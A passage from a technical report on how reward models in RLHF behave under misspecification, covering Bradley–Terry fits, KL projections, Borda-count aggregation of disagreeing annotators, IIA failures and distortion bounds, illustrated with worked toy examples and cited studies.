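Pukdee and colleagues checked the prediction on synthetic data with 16 possible responses. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry win rates so that no reward could produce them, while keeping the projection at the same known reward $r^*$. They then trained a small neural network on each version. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned reward, measured against $r^*$, fell from 0.24 to 0.10 on the original win rates and from 0.25 to 0.07 on the altered ones. The average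 error in predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the original data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the altered data. Because the learned reward converged similarly well on both versions, its convergence gave no sign of misspecification.

A perfect fit to the comparisons doesn't show that the learned reward is the intended one either. Developers sometimes make preference data by drawing each "preferred" response from one generator, $p_+$, and each "rejected" response independently from another, $p_-$. Pukdee and colleagues prove that such data always satisfy the Bradley–Terry model, with the score

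$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

A response that the good generator gives 30% of the time and the bad one 10% of the time scores $\log(0.3/0.1) = \log 3 \approx 1.10$, while an excellent response that both give equally often scores 0. A class that contains this score is realizable for the comparisons, even though the score only measures which generator a response is likely to have come from.

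### Three answers and one feature

A short, a medium and a long answer to the same prompt have lengths 0, 1 and 2. People like the medium answer best: the true rewards are 0 for short, 2 for medium and 1 for long, and people choose by the Bradley–Terry model. The developer's reward model is $r_\theta = \theta\times\text{length}$. (The example and all its figures are own arithmetic.)

For a pair whose lengths differ by $\ell$, let $\omega$ be the true probability that the longer answer wins. The model predicts $\sigma(\theta\ell)$, and the derivative of the pair's expected log loss with respect to $\theta$ is

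$$\ell\,\big(\sigma(\theta \ell) - \omega\big).$$

At the minimum, the average of these derivatives over the comparisons is zero. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the condition is

$$\underbrace{\sigma(\theta)-\sigma(2)}_{\text{short, medium}} + \underbrace{2\,\big(\sigma(2\theta)-\sigma(1)\big)}_{\text{short, long}} + \underbrace{\sigma(\theta)-\sigma(-1)}_{\text{medium, long}} = 0,$$

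which simplifies to $\sigma(\theta)+\sigma(2\theta) = 1.306$. The solution is $\theta\approx 0.43$. The fitted rewards are 0, 0.43 and 0.85, so the model ranks the long answer first, though it is only the second best.

Now suppose the developer drops the short answer from the comparisons because people rarely choose it. Only the medium–long comparison is left, so $\sigma(\theta)=\sigma(-1)$ and $\theta=-1$. The fitted rewards become 0, −1 and −2 for the short, medium and long answers, so the model ranks the short answer first even though it is the worst of the three.

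| Pair | True win rate of the longer answer | Prediction, all pairs equally often | Prediction, only medium against long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, medium | 88% | 60% | 27% |
| Short, long | 73% | 70% | 12% |
| Medium, long | 27% | 60% | 27% |

The model perfectly fits the dataset that leads to the worst ranking. With equal counts, the best model in the class has a loss 0.141 nats per comparison higher than the truth, and a model that predicts 50% for everything has a loss 0.183 higher, so a suspicious developer might notice the poor fit. With only medium and long answers, the best model's extra loss is zero, so no test on those comparisons could reveal the problem.

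The ranking can reverse even if some comparisons still include the short answer. If the other two pairs share the remaining comparisons equally, $\theta$ becomes negative once comparisons of medium against long make up more than about 65% of the data. No choice of pairs would put the medium answer first, because a straight line in length is always highest at one end.

### When the limit is right anyway

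A misspecified model sometimes still converges to the true parameter. The test is whether the average derivative in the first-order condition is zero at that parameter. In the toy case with one feature out of two, the true weight on detail is 1. When the developer matches every pair for accuracy, the derivative at $w=1$ is $\sigma(1)-\sigma(1)=0$, so training stops there. On the original comparisons, the derivative at $w=1$ is $0.731-0.842=-0.111$, so training raises $w$ above 1.

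*Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) applies this check to a learner that sees pairs of samples from a distribution with an unknown parameter $\theta^*$, and a label that always picks the sample with the higher true score. The learner fits the samples by maximum likelihood and the labels by logistic loss, as if the labels had Bradley–Terry noise. The optimum may then differ from $\theta^*$, even though the class contains the distribution that produced the samples. A sufficient condition for recovering $\theta^*$ is that the derivative of the preference term averages to zero at $\theta^*$. When the score is the log-probability of the sample, this condition holds for normal distributions with known covariance and Laplace distributions with known scale.

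*Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods* (Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux, 1984) proves more generally that a wrong likelihood estimates the parameters of a mean correctly if and only if the assumed distributions form a linear exponential family, such as the normal with fixed variance, the Poisson or the Bernoulli. The formula for the mean must still be right, but the rest of the distribution can be wrong.

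This helps if annotators give numerical ratings. It doesn't help much with comparisons, because the win rate determines the whole distribution of a single choice. Requiring the class to contain the true mean is therefore the same as requiring it to contain the true preference probabilities.

### Standard errors and posteriors

With finite data, the estimate scatters around $\bar\theta$. Let $A$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss at $\bar\theta$, and let $B$ be the covariance of the gradient of one observation's loss there. For large $n$, the covariance of the estimate is approximately

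$$\frac{1}{n}\,A^{-1}BA^{-1}.$$

Statisticians call this the *sandwich* variance because $A^{-1}$ appears on both sides of $B$. If the model is correct, $A=B$ and the formula reduces to the usual $A^{-1}/n$. The standard tests rely on that equality, so White replaced them with tests that use the full expression.

Suppose that ratings of a response have variance 4, but the model assumes a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean. Monfort and colleagues cover this case, so the estimate still converges to the true mean. But $A=1$ and $B=4$, so with 100 ratings the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.1 when the real one is 0.2. A nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only 67% of the time (own arithmetic). $A$ and $B$ can also be equal when the model is wrong, as in the toy case with one feature out of two, where both are 0.133.

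Bayesian posteriors concentrate on the same point. The posterior density at $\theta$, relative to the density at $\bar\theta$, is the ratio of the priors times $e^{-n(L_n(\theta)-L_n(\bar\theta))}$, and the difference in the exponent tends to the difference in KL divergence from the truth. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) credits Robert Berk's 1966 paper as an early source of this result. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart (2012) showed that, under regularity conditions, the posterior becomes approximately normal around $\bar\theta$ with covariance $A^{-1}/n$. This is the usual covariance formula without the sandwich correction, so Bayesian intervals can be overconfident in the same way as ordinary ones.

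Even a correct standard error measures only uncertainty about which member of the class is nearest. In the example with three answers and equal counts, 10,000 comparisons give a posterior centred near 0.43 with a standard deviation of about 0.015 (own arithmetic). The learner is practically certain that the long answer is best, and more data would make it more certain.

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers from a user's choices how much weight the user gives to each of several rewards. Its posterior concentrates on the weights that minimise expected log loss, which are the user's true weights if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds. In simulations, its nominal 90% intervals contained the true weights, scaled by a temperature, 88.9% of the time with 10 comparisons and 89.2% with 25. But these simulations drew the weights from the prior and the choices from the model.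 Bayesian intervals then have the right coverage on average by construction, so the result checks the computation but gives no evidence about users whose choices fit no set of weights.

### More than one nearest point

Sometimes several parameters minimise the expected loss. The milder form occurs when they make the same predictions on every pair in the data. Suppose the developer with the three answers adds squared length as a second feature:

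$$r = \theta_1\times\text{length} + \theta_2\times\text{length}^2.$$

The class now contains the true reward, at $\theta_1=3.5$ and $\theta_2=-1.5$. If the data still compare only medium with long answers, every solution of $\theta_1+3\theta_2=-1$ fits perfectly, including both the true reward and the old wrong one, $(-1,0)$. Gradient descent that starts at zero reaches $(-0.1,-0.3)$, which ranks the short answer first (own arithmetic). Realizability did not help, because the training algorithm determined which of these solutions was learned.

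When the reward is linear in its features, all minimisers predict the same reward differences, because the loss is strictly convex in those differences. With a neural network or a finite list of hypotheses, minimisers can make different predictions. For example, suppose a Bayesian learner has two hypotheses about responses A and B, one that A wins 80% of the time and the other that A wins 20% of the time. If A actually wins half the time, both hypotheses are 0.223 nats from the truth, so both are minimisers.

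Each win for A multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 4, and each loss divides them by 4. After 10,000 comparisons, there is a 98% chance that the learner gives one hypothesis more than 99% probability, and it is equally likely to be either one. If the comparisons continue, the hypothesis the learner favors will change infinitely often (own arithmetic), but at almost any particular time the learner will appear to have settled.

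### When the Bayesian posterior misses the nearest point

A Bayesian learner predicts with a mixture of hypotheses, so its predictions can be better than those of any single hypothesis in the class. For example, an equal mixture of two hypotheses can predict exactly 50% when neither does alone. Grünwald and van Ommen found a case where this effect leads the posterior away from the hypothesis nearest the true distribution.

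In their simplest experiment, a coin toss decides how to produce each data point. On heads, the input is uniform between −1 and 1 and the output is normal noise with mean zero. On tails, both input and output are exactly zero. The learner fits polynomials of various degrees, and its model's only error is the assumption that the noise has the same variance at every input. The nearest member of the class in KL divergence is the flat line at zero, which is also the true average output at every input. This line belongs to the simplest of the polynomial models, which has substantial prior weight.

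As the data grew, the posterior moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree rather than to the flat line, where we would expect it to concentrate. These polynomials were far from the truth in KL divergence and predicted the output badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the same learner without the points at zero, it performed very well. In a related test with one large but finite model, the posterior eventually concentrated on the nearest member, but this took far more data than it would have with a correct model.

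This happens because Bayesian learning averages over curves. Every curve in the class has the same noise at every input, but the real data have less noise at zero. A mixture of many curves that agree at zero and diverge elsewhere can reproduce this pattern, so it has a lower log loss than the flat line. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that ordinary Bayesian learning is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss.

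This agrees with the $\log(1/w)$ bound from the grain-of-truth argument. That bound is an agnostic guarantee because it also holds against any false hypothesis on the list. But it does not show where the posterior weight goes or how well the learner does on another measure, such as squared error.

They propose to fix this by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta<1$, the *learning rate*, so that the data move the posterior more slowly. Their method gave $\eta\approx 0.4$ for 100 data points, and the predictions became good. In the ratings example above, $\eta=1/4$ would give the posterior exactly the right width (own arithmetic). Jewson notes that a single learning rate cannot in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter at once.

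Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrate the failure by simulation and say more study is needed to tell whether it occurs in real-world data. It still matters when reading a proof, because the theorems that establish concentration on the nearest member need stronger conditions than those for a correct model. Anyone who cites these theorems in a proof has to verify those conditions.

### Other losses have other limits

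With log loss, the learner converges to the KL projection, and a different loss leads to a different "best" member of the model class. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models by the scores whose differences are closest, in squared error, to the log-odds of one model beating another. These log-odds come from estimated win rates for every pair of models, and are averaged over the two orders of display to cancel any preference for the answer shown first. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this recovers the usual scores.

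Their projection gives every pair the same weight however often people compared it. Applied to the one-feature model of the three answers, it gives

$$\theta = \frac{1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 1 + 1\cdot(-1)}{1^2+2^2+1^2} = 0.5.$$

When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the unweighted squared error gives 0.5, close to the 0.43 from log loss. If 80% of the comparisons were medium against long and the other two pairs had 10% each, log loss would give −0.31 and rank the short answer first, while the unweighted squared error would still give 0.5 and rank the long answer first (own arithmetic). The unweighted squared error needs some comparisons of every pair, so it is undefined for the dataset without short answers.

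Jewson describes another weakness of log loss. It has no upper limit, so a single observation to which the model gave nearly zero probability can move the estimate a long way. Losses that limit the influence of outliers avoid this, and many of them still find the true parameter when the model is correct. When the model is wrong, they converge to different parameters from the same data.

### The two directions of KL divergence

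Maximum likelihood minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\text{truth}\,\|\,\text{model})$. Swapping the arguments can change the answer completely. Suppose an ideal assistant writes two-sentence answers that are both formal 49% of the time, both informal 49% of the time, and mixed 2% of the time. The model class can only choose each sentence's style independently, making it formal with probability $s$. (The figures are own arithmetic.)

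| $s$ | Share of mixed answers | KL(truth ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ truth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | **0.60** | 1.27 |
| 0.024 or 0.976 | 5% | 2.96 | **0.67** |

Putting the truth first heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to answers the truth can produce, so the best fit is $s=0.5$, which covers both styles but mixes them in half of all answers. If the model comes first, the penalty is large where it gives probability to answers that have almost none under the truth, so the best fit nearly always uses a single style. Either style fits equally well, so there are two nearest points.

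Two-stage RLHF uses both directions of the KL divergence. Fitting the reward model minimizes a divergence with the true win rates as the first argument. The policy stage maximizes, for each prompt, a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$, where the trained policy comes first and its target second. So if the policy class cannot express the target, this stage tends to favour a policy that concentrates on part of the target's behaviour over one that spreads across all of it.

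Authors label the two directions of KL divergence inconsistently. In machine learning, "reverse KL" usually means that the model comes first, while in information geometry, "reverse I-projection" means that the truth comes first. Authors also use "the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$" for either order. Readers can reliably identify the order from the distribution over which the formula takes its average. The truth comes first if the average is over the data, and the model comes first if it is over the model's samples.

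## Fitting one reward to people who disagree

In the examples so far, the reward model failed because it lacked a feature, and a richer model would have fixed the problem. But some comparison data have win rates that no assignment of scores to responses can reproduce, so no reward model can fit them, however large. Pooling the choices of people who want different things can produce such data. It can also produce data that a reward fits perfectly but from which we can learn little about what is best for those people.

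### A cycle

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. (Figures in this example are own arithmetic unless a source is named.) As noted earlier, no reward function can produce such a cycle. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its extra loss per comparison is

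$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.082 \text{ nats}.$$

This is the KL projection from the previous section, applied to a class that contains every possible reward. Since all the scores are equal, the policy stage leaves the reference policy unchanged.

The result is worse if the developer collects only A–B and B–C comparisons. Each pair then fits perfectly with a gap of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, so A scores 1.69 above C. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give the general formula for the pair that nobody compared:

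$$p_{AC} = \frac{p_{AB}\,p_{BC}}{p_{AB}\,p_{BC} + (1-p_{AB})(1-p_{BC})} = \frac{0.49}{0.49+0.09} \approx 0.84.$$

The true figure is 0.30. Held-out comparisons of the same pairs would not reveal the error, as with the medium and long answers in the previous section.

The formula is also very sensitive when preferences are strong. In an example from Xu and Kankanhalli, one of the two known win rates is 0.02 and training puts the other at either 0.9801 or 0.9999, both about 1% from the 0.99 in the data. The prediction for the third pair is 0.50 in the first case and 0.995 in the second. (They print 0.96 for the second, but their formula gives 0.995.)

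A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call this a Condorcet cycle, the standard name in *social choice theory*, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

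Disagreement alone cannot raise all three win rates above two thirds. A consistent person can hold at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the rates add up to at most 2. The same limit holds if each person chooses with Bradley–Terry noise around their own scores. At 70% the rates add up to 2.1, so some people's own choices must form a cycle, perhaps because they judge each pair by a different quality. If a tenth of people choose this way and the rest divide equally among the three rankings, every rate is exactly 70%.

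### What pooled training computes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is one example, and the instructions the annotator followed are another. They prove that training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. The Borda count of a response is its average win rate against all $m$ candidate responses, with a tie against itself:

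$$B(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{z}\omega(y\succ z),$$

where $\omega(y\succ z)$ is the share of pooled choices that favour $y$ over $z$.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which means that each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_z \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = B(y).$$

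The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher learned reward. This holds regardless of why people chose as they did. The equation appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, though he assumed that Bradley–Terry strengths generated the results.

The theorem needs unlimited data, a score for each response that can be set independently of the others, and every pair to be compared equally often. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also cover training with a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that the loss has a minimum.) Halpern and colleagues relax the last condition by allowing both responses in a pair to be drawn independently from any one distribution, and the Borda count then averages over opponents from that distribution. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*,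 see no obvious way to extend the result to pairs drawn in other ways. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a developer who deliberately matches strong responses against each other.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the result with three responses, which we can call bold, safe and plain. The bold response has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. The safe response has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%, all of whom give the bold response a value of 0. The plain response has a value of 2 for everyone. People always choose the response they value more, so 60% choose bold over either of the others, and 90% choose safe over plain.

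| Response | Average utility | Borda count | Fitted reward (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 6.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| Safe | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Plain | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The bold response has the highest average utility and wins a majority against each alternative, and the majority preferences contain no cycle. The reward model still ranks the safe response first because it beats the plain one so often.

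The order therefore depends on how many plain responses the developer samples. When the two responses in each pair are drawn independently, the bold response ranks first only if plain ones make up less than a quarter of the draws (own arithmetic). Adding paraphrases of the plain response can reverse the order of the other two, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues expect this to matter for language models, which often produce one answer in many wordings. They describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the developer must decide how to measure closeness.

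### When the Borda order matches average utility

Consider two responses and two groups. In the first group, 60% of the population, people prefer A by 1 unit of utility. The other 40% prefer B by 10 units. Everyone chooses without noise. (The figures in this example are own arithmetic.)

A wins 60% of comparisons, so the fitted reward puts A ahead by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, but B is better on average by $0.4\times 10 - 0.6\times 1 = 3.4$ units. If the reference policy gives each response half the time and the penalty $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained policy gives A 98% of the time. The reward model has no approximation error here, because a gap of 0.41 exactly reproduces the only win rate in the data.

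If the second group preferred B by 0.1 instead of 10, the comparisons would be identical, but A would be better on average by 0.56. No method that uses only these comparisons can distinguish the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every deterministic learning method gets the order of average utilities wrong for some population, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

They also show that the Borda order matches average utility if individual deviations from each response's average utility are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each, with a mild condition ruling out gaps around zero. This holds, for instance, if each person's utility for a response is a common value plus independent normal noise. The two-group case violates the condition. With independent, identically distributed deviations, the difference between a person's utilities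 for A and B would be distributed symmetrically around its average, but here 60% of people are 4.4 units on one side of that average and 40% are 6.6 units on the other.

The paper also shows that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's own rankings. A person who prefers their favourite by 10 units of utility can therefore have the same influence as someone who prefers theirs by 1 unit. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares would instead recover average utility, provided that people can report their utilities and that a unit means the same for everyone.

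Noise in people's choices can help, because people with weak preferences often choose against them, so the data partly reflect how strong preferences are. If everyone in the two-group case chose by the Bradley–Terry model, the first group would pick A only 73% of the time, and the second would almost never pick it. A's overall win rate would fall to 44%, and the reward model would rank B first, matching the ranking by average utility.

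### Detecting disagreement

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. One version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for a normal distribution. It predicts that $y$ beats $z$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(z)^2}}\right),$$

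where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over ten fixed score levels. Training maximises the likelihood of the comparisons as before. A wide distribution means that people disagree about a response, and it should stay wide however much data the developer collects.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one part of the data and the less harmful one in the other. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 2 7B as a reward model on each part and on both together. They scored 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreak* prompts, which aim to trick a chatbot into harmful answers.

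| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
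| Ten levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions score a response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalises responses that one objective favours and the other opposes. The ten-level cautious version preferred the harmful response in about 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the single-score model. Without the cautious rule, both distributional models did worse than the single-score model, so the gain came from applying that rule to the distributions. A model trained on harmlessness alone preferred the harmful response much less often still, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance.

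The distributions also reflected the mixing of the data. With the normal version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness data and 77% for harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. With the ten-level version, the figures were 63%, 53% and 41%.

The researchers had to strengthen the disagreement in the original dataset, because most of its harmlessness prompts were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, so a reward model could predict from the prompt which objective applied. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 labelled by the original objective, it agreed with the human annotators 63% of the time. The experiment is evidence that the method can detect a strong conflict between two objectives, but weaker evidence that it can detect the milder disagreements in ordinary data. The researchers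 tested only the reward models and did not train a policy on them.

The impossibility result also applies to distributional models. In the two-group case, the normal version can learn only that the fraction inside $\Phi$ is about 0.25 (own arithmetic). A small gap with little spread and a large gap with a lot of spread can both give that value, so the model cannot determine whether the strength of the minority's preference is 10 units or 0.1.

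### More than two responses at a time

Some developers show annotators several responses and ask for the best one. The usual loss is then based on the assumption that people choose each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. This assumption implies *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), meaning that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.

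Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, show how independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails for text. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and a model must guess someone's favourite pet. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each wins half the time. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers between "cat" and "feline" and leave "dog" at one half, but under IIA each option gets one third.

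The error can reverse the learned ranking. In another of their examples, 60% of people prefer one type of message, 40% prefer another, and no one has a preference between messages of the same type. Each annotator picks one of three messages, two of the popular type and one of the other. The 60% split evenly between the two popular messages, so each gets 30% of the choices, while the third message gets 40%. The fitted reward then puts the less popular type ahead by $\log(0.4/0.3) \approx 0.29$. If the same people chose between one message of each type, the fitted reward would put the popular type ahead by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.

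Xu and colleagues derive the general condition for this reversal when the base model generates the options. If a share $\zeta$ of its messages are of the popular type and annotators see $k$ options, training settles on the unpopular type whenever the popular type's share of supporters is below

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta-\zeta^k}{1-\zeta^k-(1-\zeta)^k}.$$

For pairs, this threshold is always one half, so the majority wins. With four options and $\zeta = 0.8$, the threshold is 66%, and it approaches 80% as the number of options grows (own arithmetic). A base model that writes mostly popular messages thus makes it harder for the popular type to win. The result applies to both two-stage RLHF and DPO.

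Xu and colleagues trained reward models on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. Simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When each training query contained one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each query contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model gave the GPT-3.5 answers higher scores. This matches the splitting argument, since each GPT-4 answer got about 23% of the choices and the GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. The experiment used a single prompt and no human annotators, but it shows that a neural reward model trained in the usual way can make the same error.

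Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced in the standard method, which uses pairs. Some alternative methods fail even with pairs. *Inclusive learning*, for example, uses the log-probability of a message as its reward, with the aim of making the policy reflect the range of people's preferences. Suppose there are 10 popular messages and 100 unpopular ones. Matching a 60–40 split on every pair makes each popular message 1.5 times as likely as each unpopular one. Since there are ten times as many unpopular messages, the policy produces a popular one only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because a long answer has more equivalent wordings than a short one. They prove a similar failure for another method, sequence likelihood calibration.

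### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over populations. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by their own Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,(u(y)-u(z))\big).$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. Gölz and colleagues write it as $\beta$, but this report uses $\beta$ for the KL penalty. If people pick the best possible response over the worst 99% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.60.

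With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is 2.34 at $\kappa = 4.60$. The proof builds a population in which every comparison is a coin flip although one response is much better on average. For example, let 1% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value A at 0 and every other response at 0.0043. The strong preferences of the few exactly balance the weak preferences of the many, so all win rates are 50%. But A's average utility is 0.0100 and that of each alternative is 0.0043 (own arithmetic). A method that sees only coin flips can't find A except by luck.

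RLHF without a KL penalty picks the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion is at most $D(\kappa)^2$, which is about 5.5 at $\kappa = 4.60$. They also prove that for large $\kappa$ the distortion is at least about $\kappa$, which is twice the unavoidable minimum. Learning a Nash equilibrium instead of a reward achieves that minimum.

Limiting how far the policy can move from the reference policy makes the worst case for RLHF much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in $\kappa$. In the example that shows this, response C is by far the most common in the comparisons, so the fitted rewards of A and B depend almost entirely on how each does against C. A tiny minority loves B, while the majority slightly values A. The minority's support is just enough for B to beat C more often than A does, so B gets a higher reward than A, although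 A is far better on average. Without the limit, this error would do no harm, because C has the highest reward and is also the best response. But the reference policy almost never produces C, so under the limit the trained policy can only shift between A and B, and it moves to B.

This construction requires the comparisons to come from a very different distribution than the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the two distributions are the same, which is closer to what happens when a developer collects comparisons of the model's own outputs. They also show that no bound in terms of $\kappa$ exists if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis, which considers one prompt at a time and allows the policy to be any distribution. All these losses therefore occur even when the reward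 model and the policy have unlimited capacity.

### Borda count as the intended target

A developer might reply that the Borda order is itself a reasonable target. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours responses most people find acceptable over responses that a narrower majority strongly supports, and that it ranks polarising responses lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that maximising average utility can serve the people with the most extreme preferences, which might be dangerous. They also prove that among voting rules that award points by rank, Borda is the only one a developer can compute from pairwise win rates alone. On this view, the safe response in the example above is rightly ranked first.

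If the developer takes this position, the proof shows convergence to a ranking by average win rate, among these annotators and against these candidate responses, rather than to people's true reward. The developer then has to argue that this ranking is worth having.

Part of that argument is over whether the strength of preferences should count. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains a little convenience, while some students may not learn how they could afford college. Critics of Borda count also say it favours bland responses. Annotators can also manipulate it. Someone who wants the bold response to win could claim to prefer the plain response to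 the safe one, which lowers the safe response's count.

The developer must also check that training computes a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. Training then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many other responses they beat by majority vote. In the three-response example, this rule would put the bold response first.

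The argument also depends on the theorem's assumption that each response can take any score. Borda count never ranks a response above one that everybody prefers to it, but a restricted reward model can. Halpern and colleagues report that Ge and colleagues proved this for linear rewards under a broad family of losses, including log loss. It can happen with the model that scores answers by length alone, for example if everyone ranks the medium answer first, the long one second and the short one last. If all pairs are equally common, the fitted weight on length is 0.76, so the model ranks the long answer above the medium one (own arithmetic).

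Finally, the theorem concerns only the order of the rewards, while the trained policy also depends on the size of the gaps between them. A response with a higher Borda count gains more probability relative to the reference policy, but the Borda order does not determine how much more.

A developer who wants something other than Borda count needs different data, since more comparisons of the same kind would only estimate the same win rates more precisely. With one comparison per person, a population indifferent between two responses looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite results that two comparisons from each person can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population, under some assumptions about its structure. To use these results, the developer has to record which comparisons came from the same person.

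## Assuming the wrong model of how people choose

Learning can also go wrong with a single person whose values are consistent and whose true reward is in the model class. To infer a reward from choices, a learner needs a *choice model*, such as Bradley–Terry, which gives the probability of each choice under each possible reward. If the person chooses by a different rule from the one the learner uses, training fits the reward to the person's errors as well as to their values.

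### A short-sighted person read as far-sighted

Suppose that someone can have a snack now or walk three steps to a meal. The snack is worth 1 to them and the meal 4, but they are short-sighted, so each step of delay halves the weight they give to a reward. The meal then counts for only $4\times 0.5^3 = 0.5$, and with Bradley–Terry noise they choose it $\sigma(0.5-1) = 38\%$ of the time. (The example and its figures are own arithmetic.)

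The learner knows the value of the snack and has to infer the value $v$ of the meal. It may pick any number, so the true reward is in the class. But its choice model assumes that people are far-sighted and keep 90% of a reward's weight per step. The best fit therefore solves

$$0.9^3\,v - 1 = 0.5 - 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \approx 0.69.$$

The learner predicts this person's choices perfectly and concludes that the person prefers the snack to the meal. If a robot could bring either one immediately, the person would choose the meal 95% of the time, but the learner would predict 42%.

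Adding choices where the meal is one step away would expose the problem, because those choices fit only $v \approx 2.22$. A more flexible reward model could hide it again by giving the meal a different value at each distance.

A richer reward class can supply a missing feature, but when the choice model is wrong, a richer class can also let the learner fit more of the person's errors as if they were values. The learner still converges to the KL projection, which minimizes KL(real choices ‖ predicted choices), but this divergence can now be zero at the wrong reward.

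### A small error in the wrong place

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate a choice model has to be. Let $\pi^*(a\mid s;\theta)$ be the probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$ when their reward has parameters $\theta$, and let $\tilde\pi$ be the learner's model of it. The true parameters are $\theta^*$, and the learner's maximum likelihood estimate under $\tilde\pi$ is $\tilde\theta$.

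Their first theorem is a negative result. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any dataset and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a possible person for whom $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)$ is below $\varepsilon$ in every state and under every reward, yet the squared distance between $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ is more than half the largest that the parameter set allows. Each action in the dataset is also the one with the highest probability density under this person's policy.

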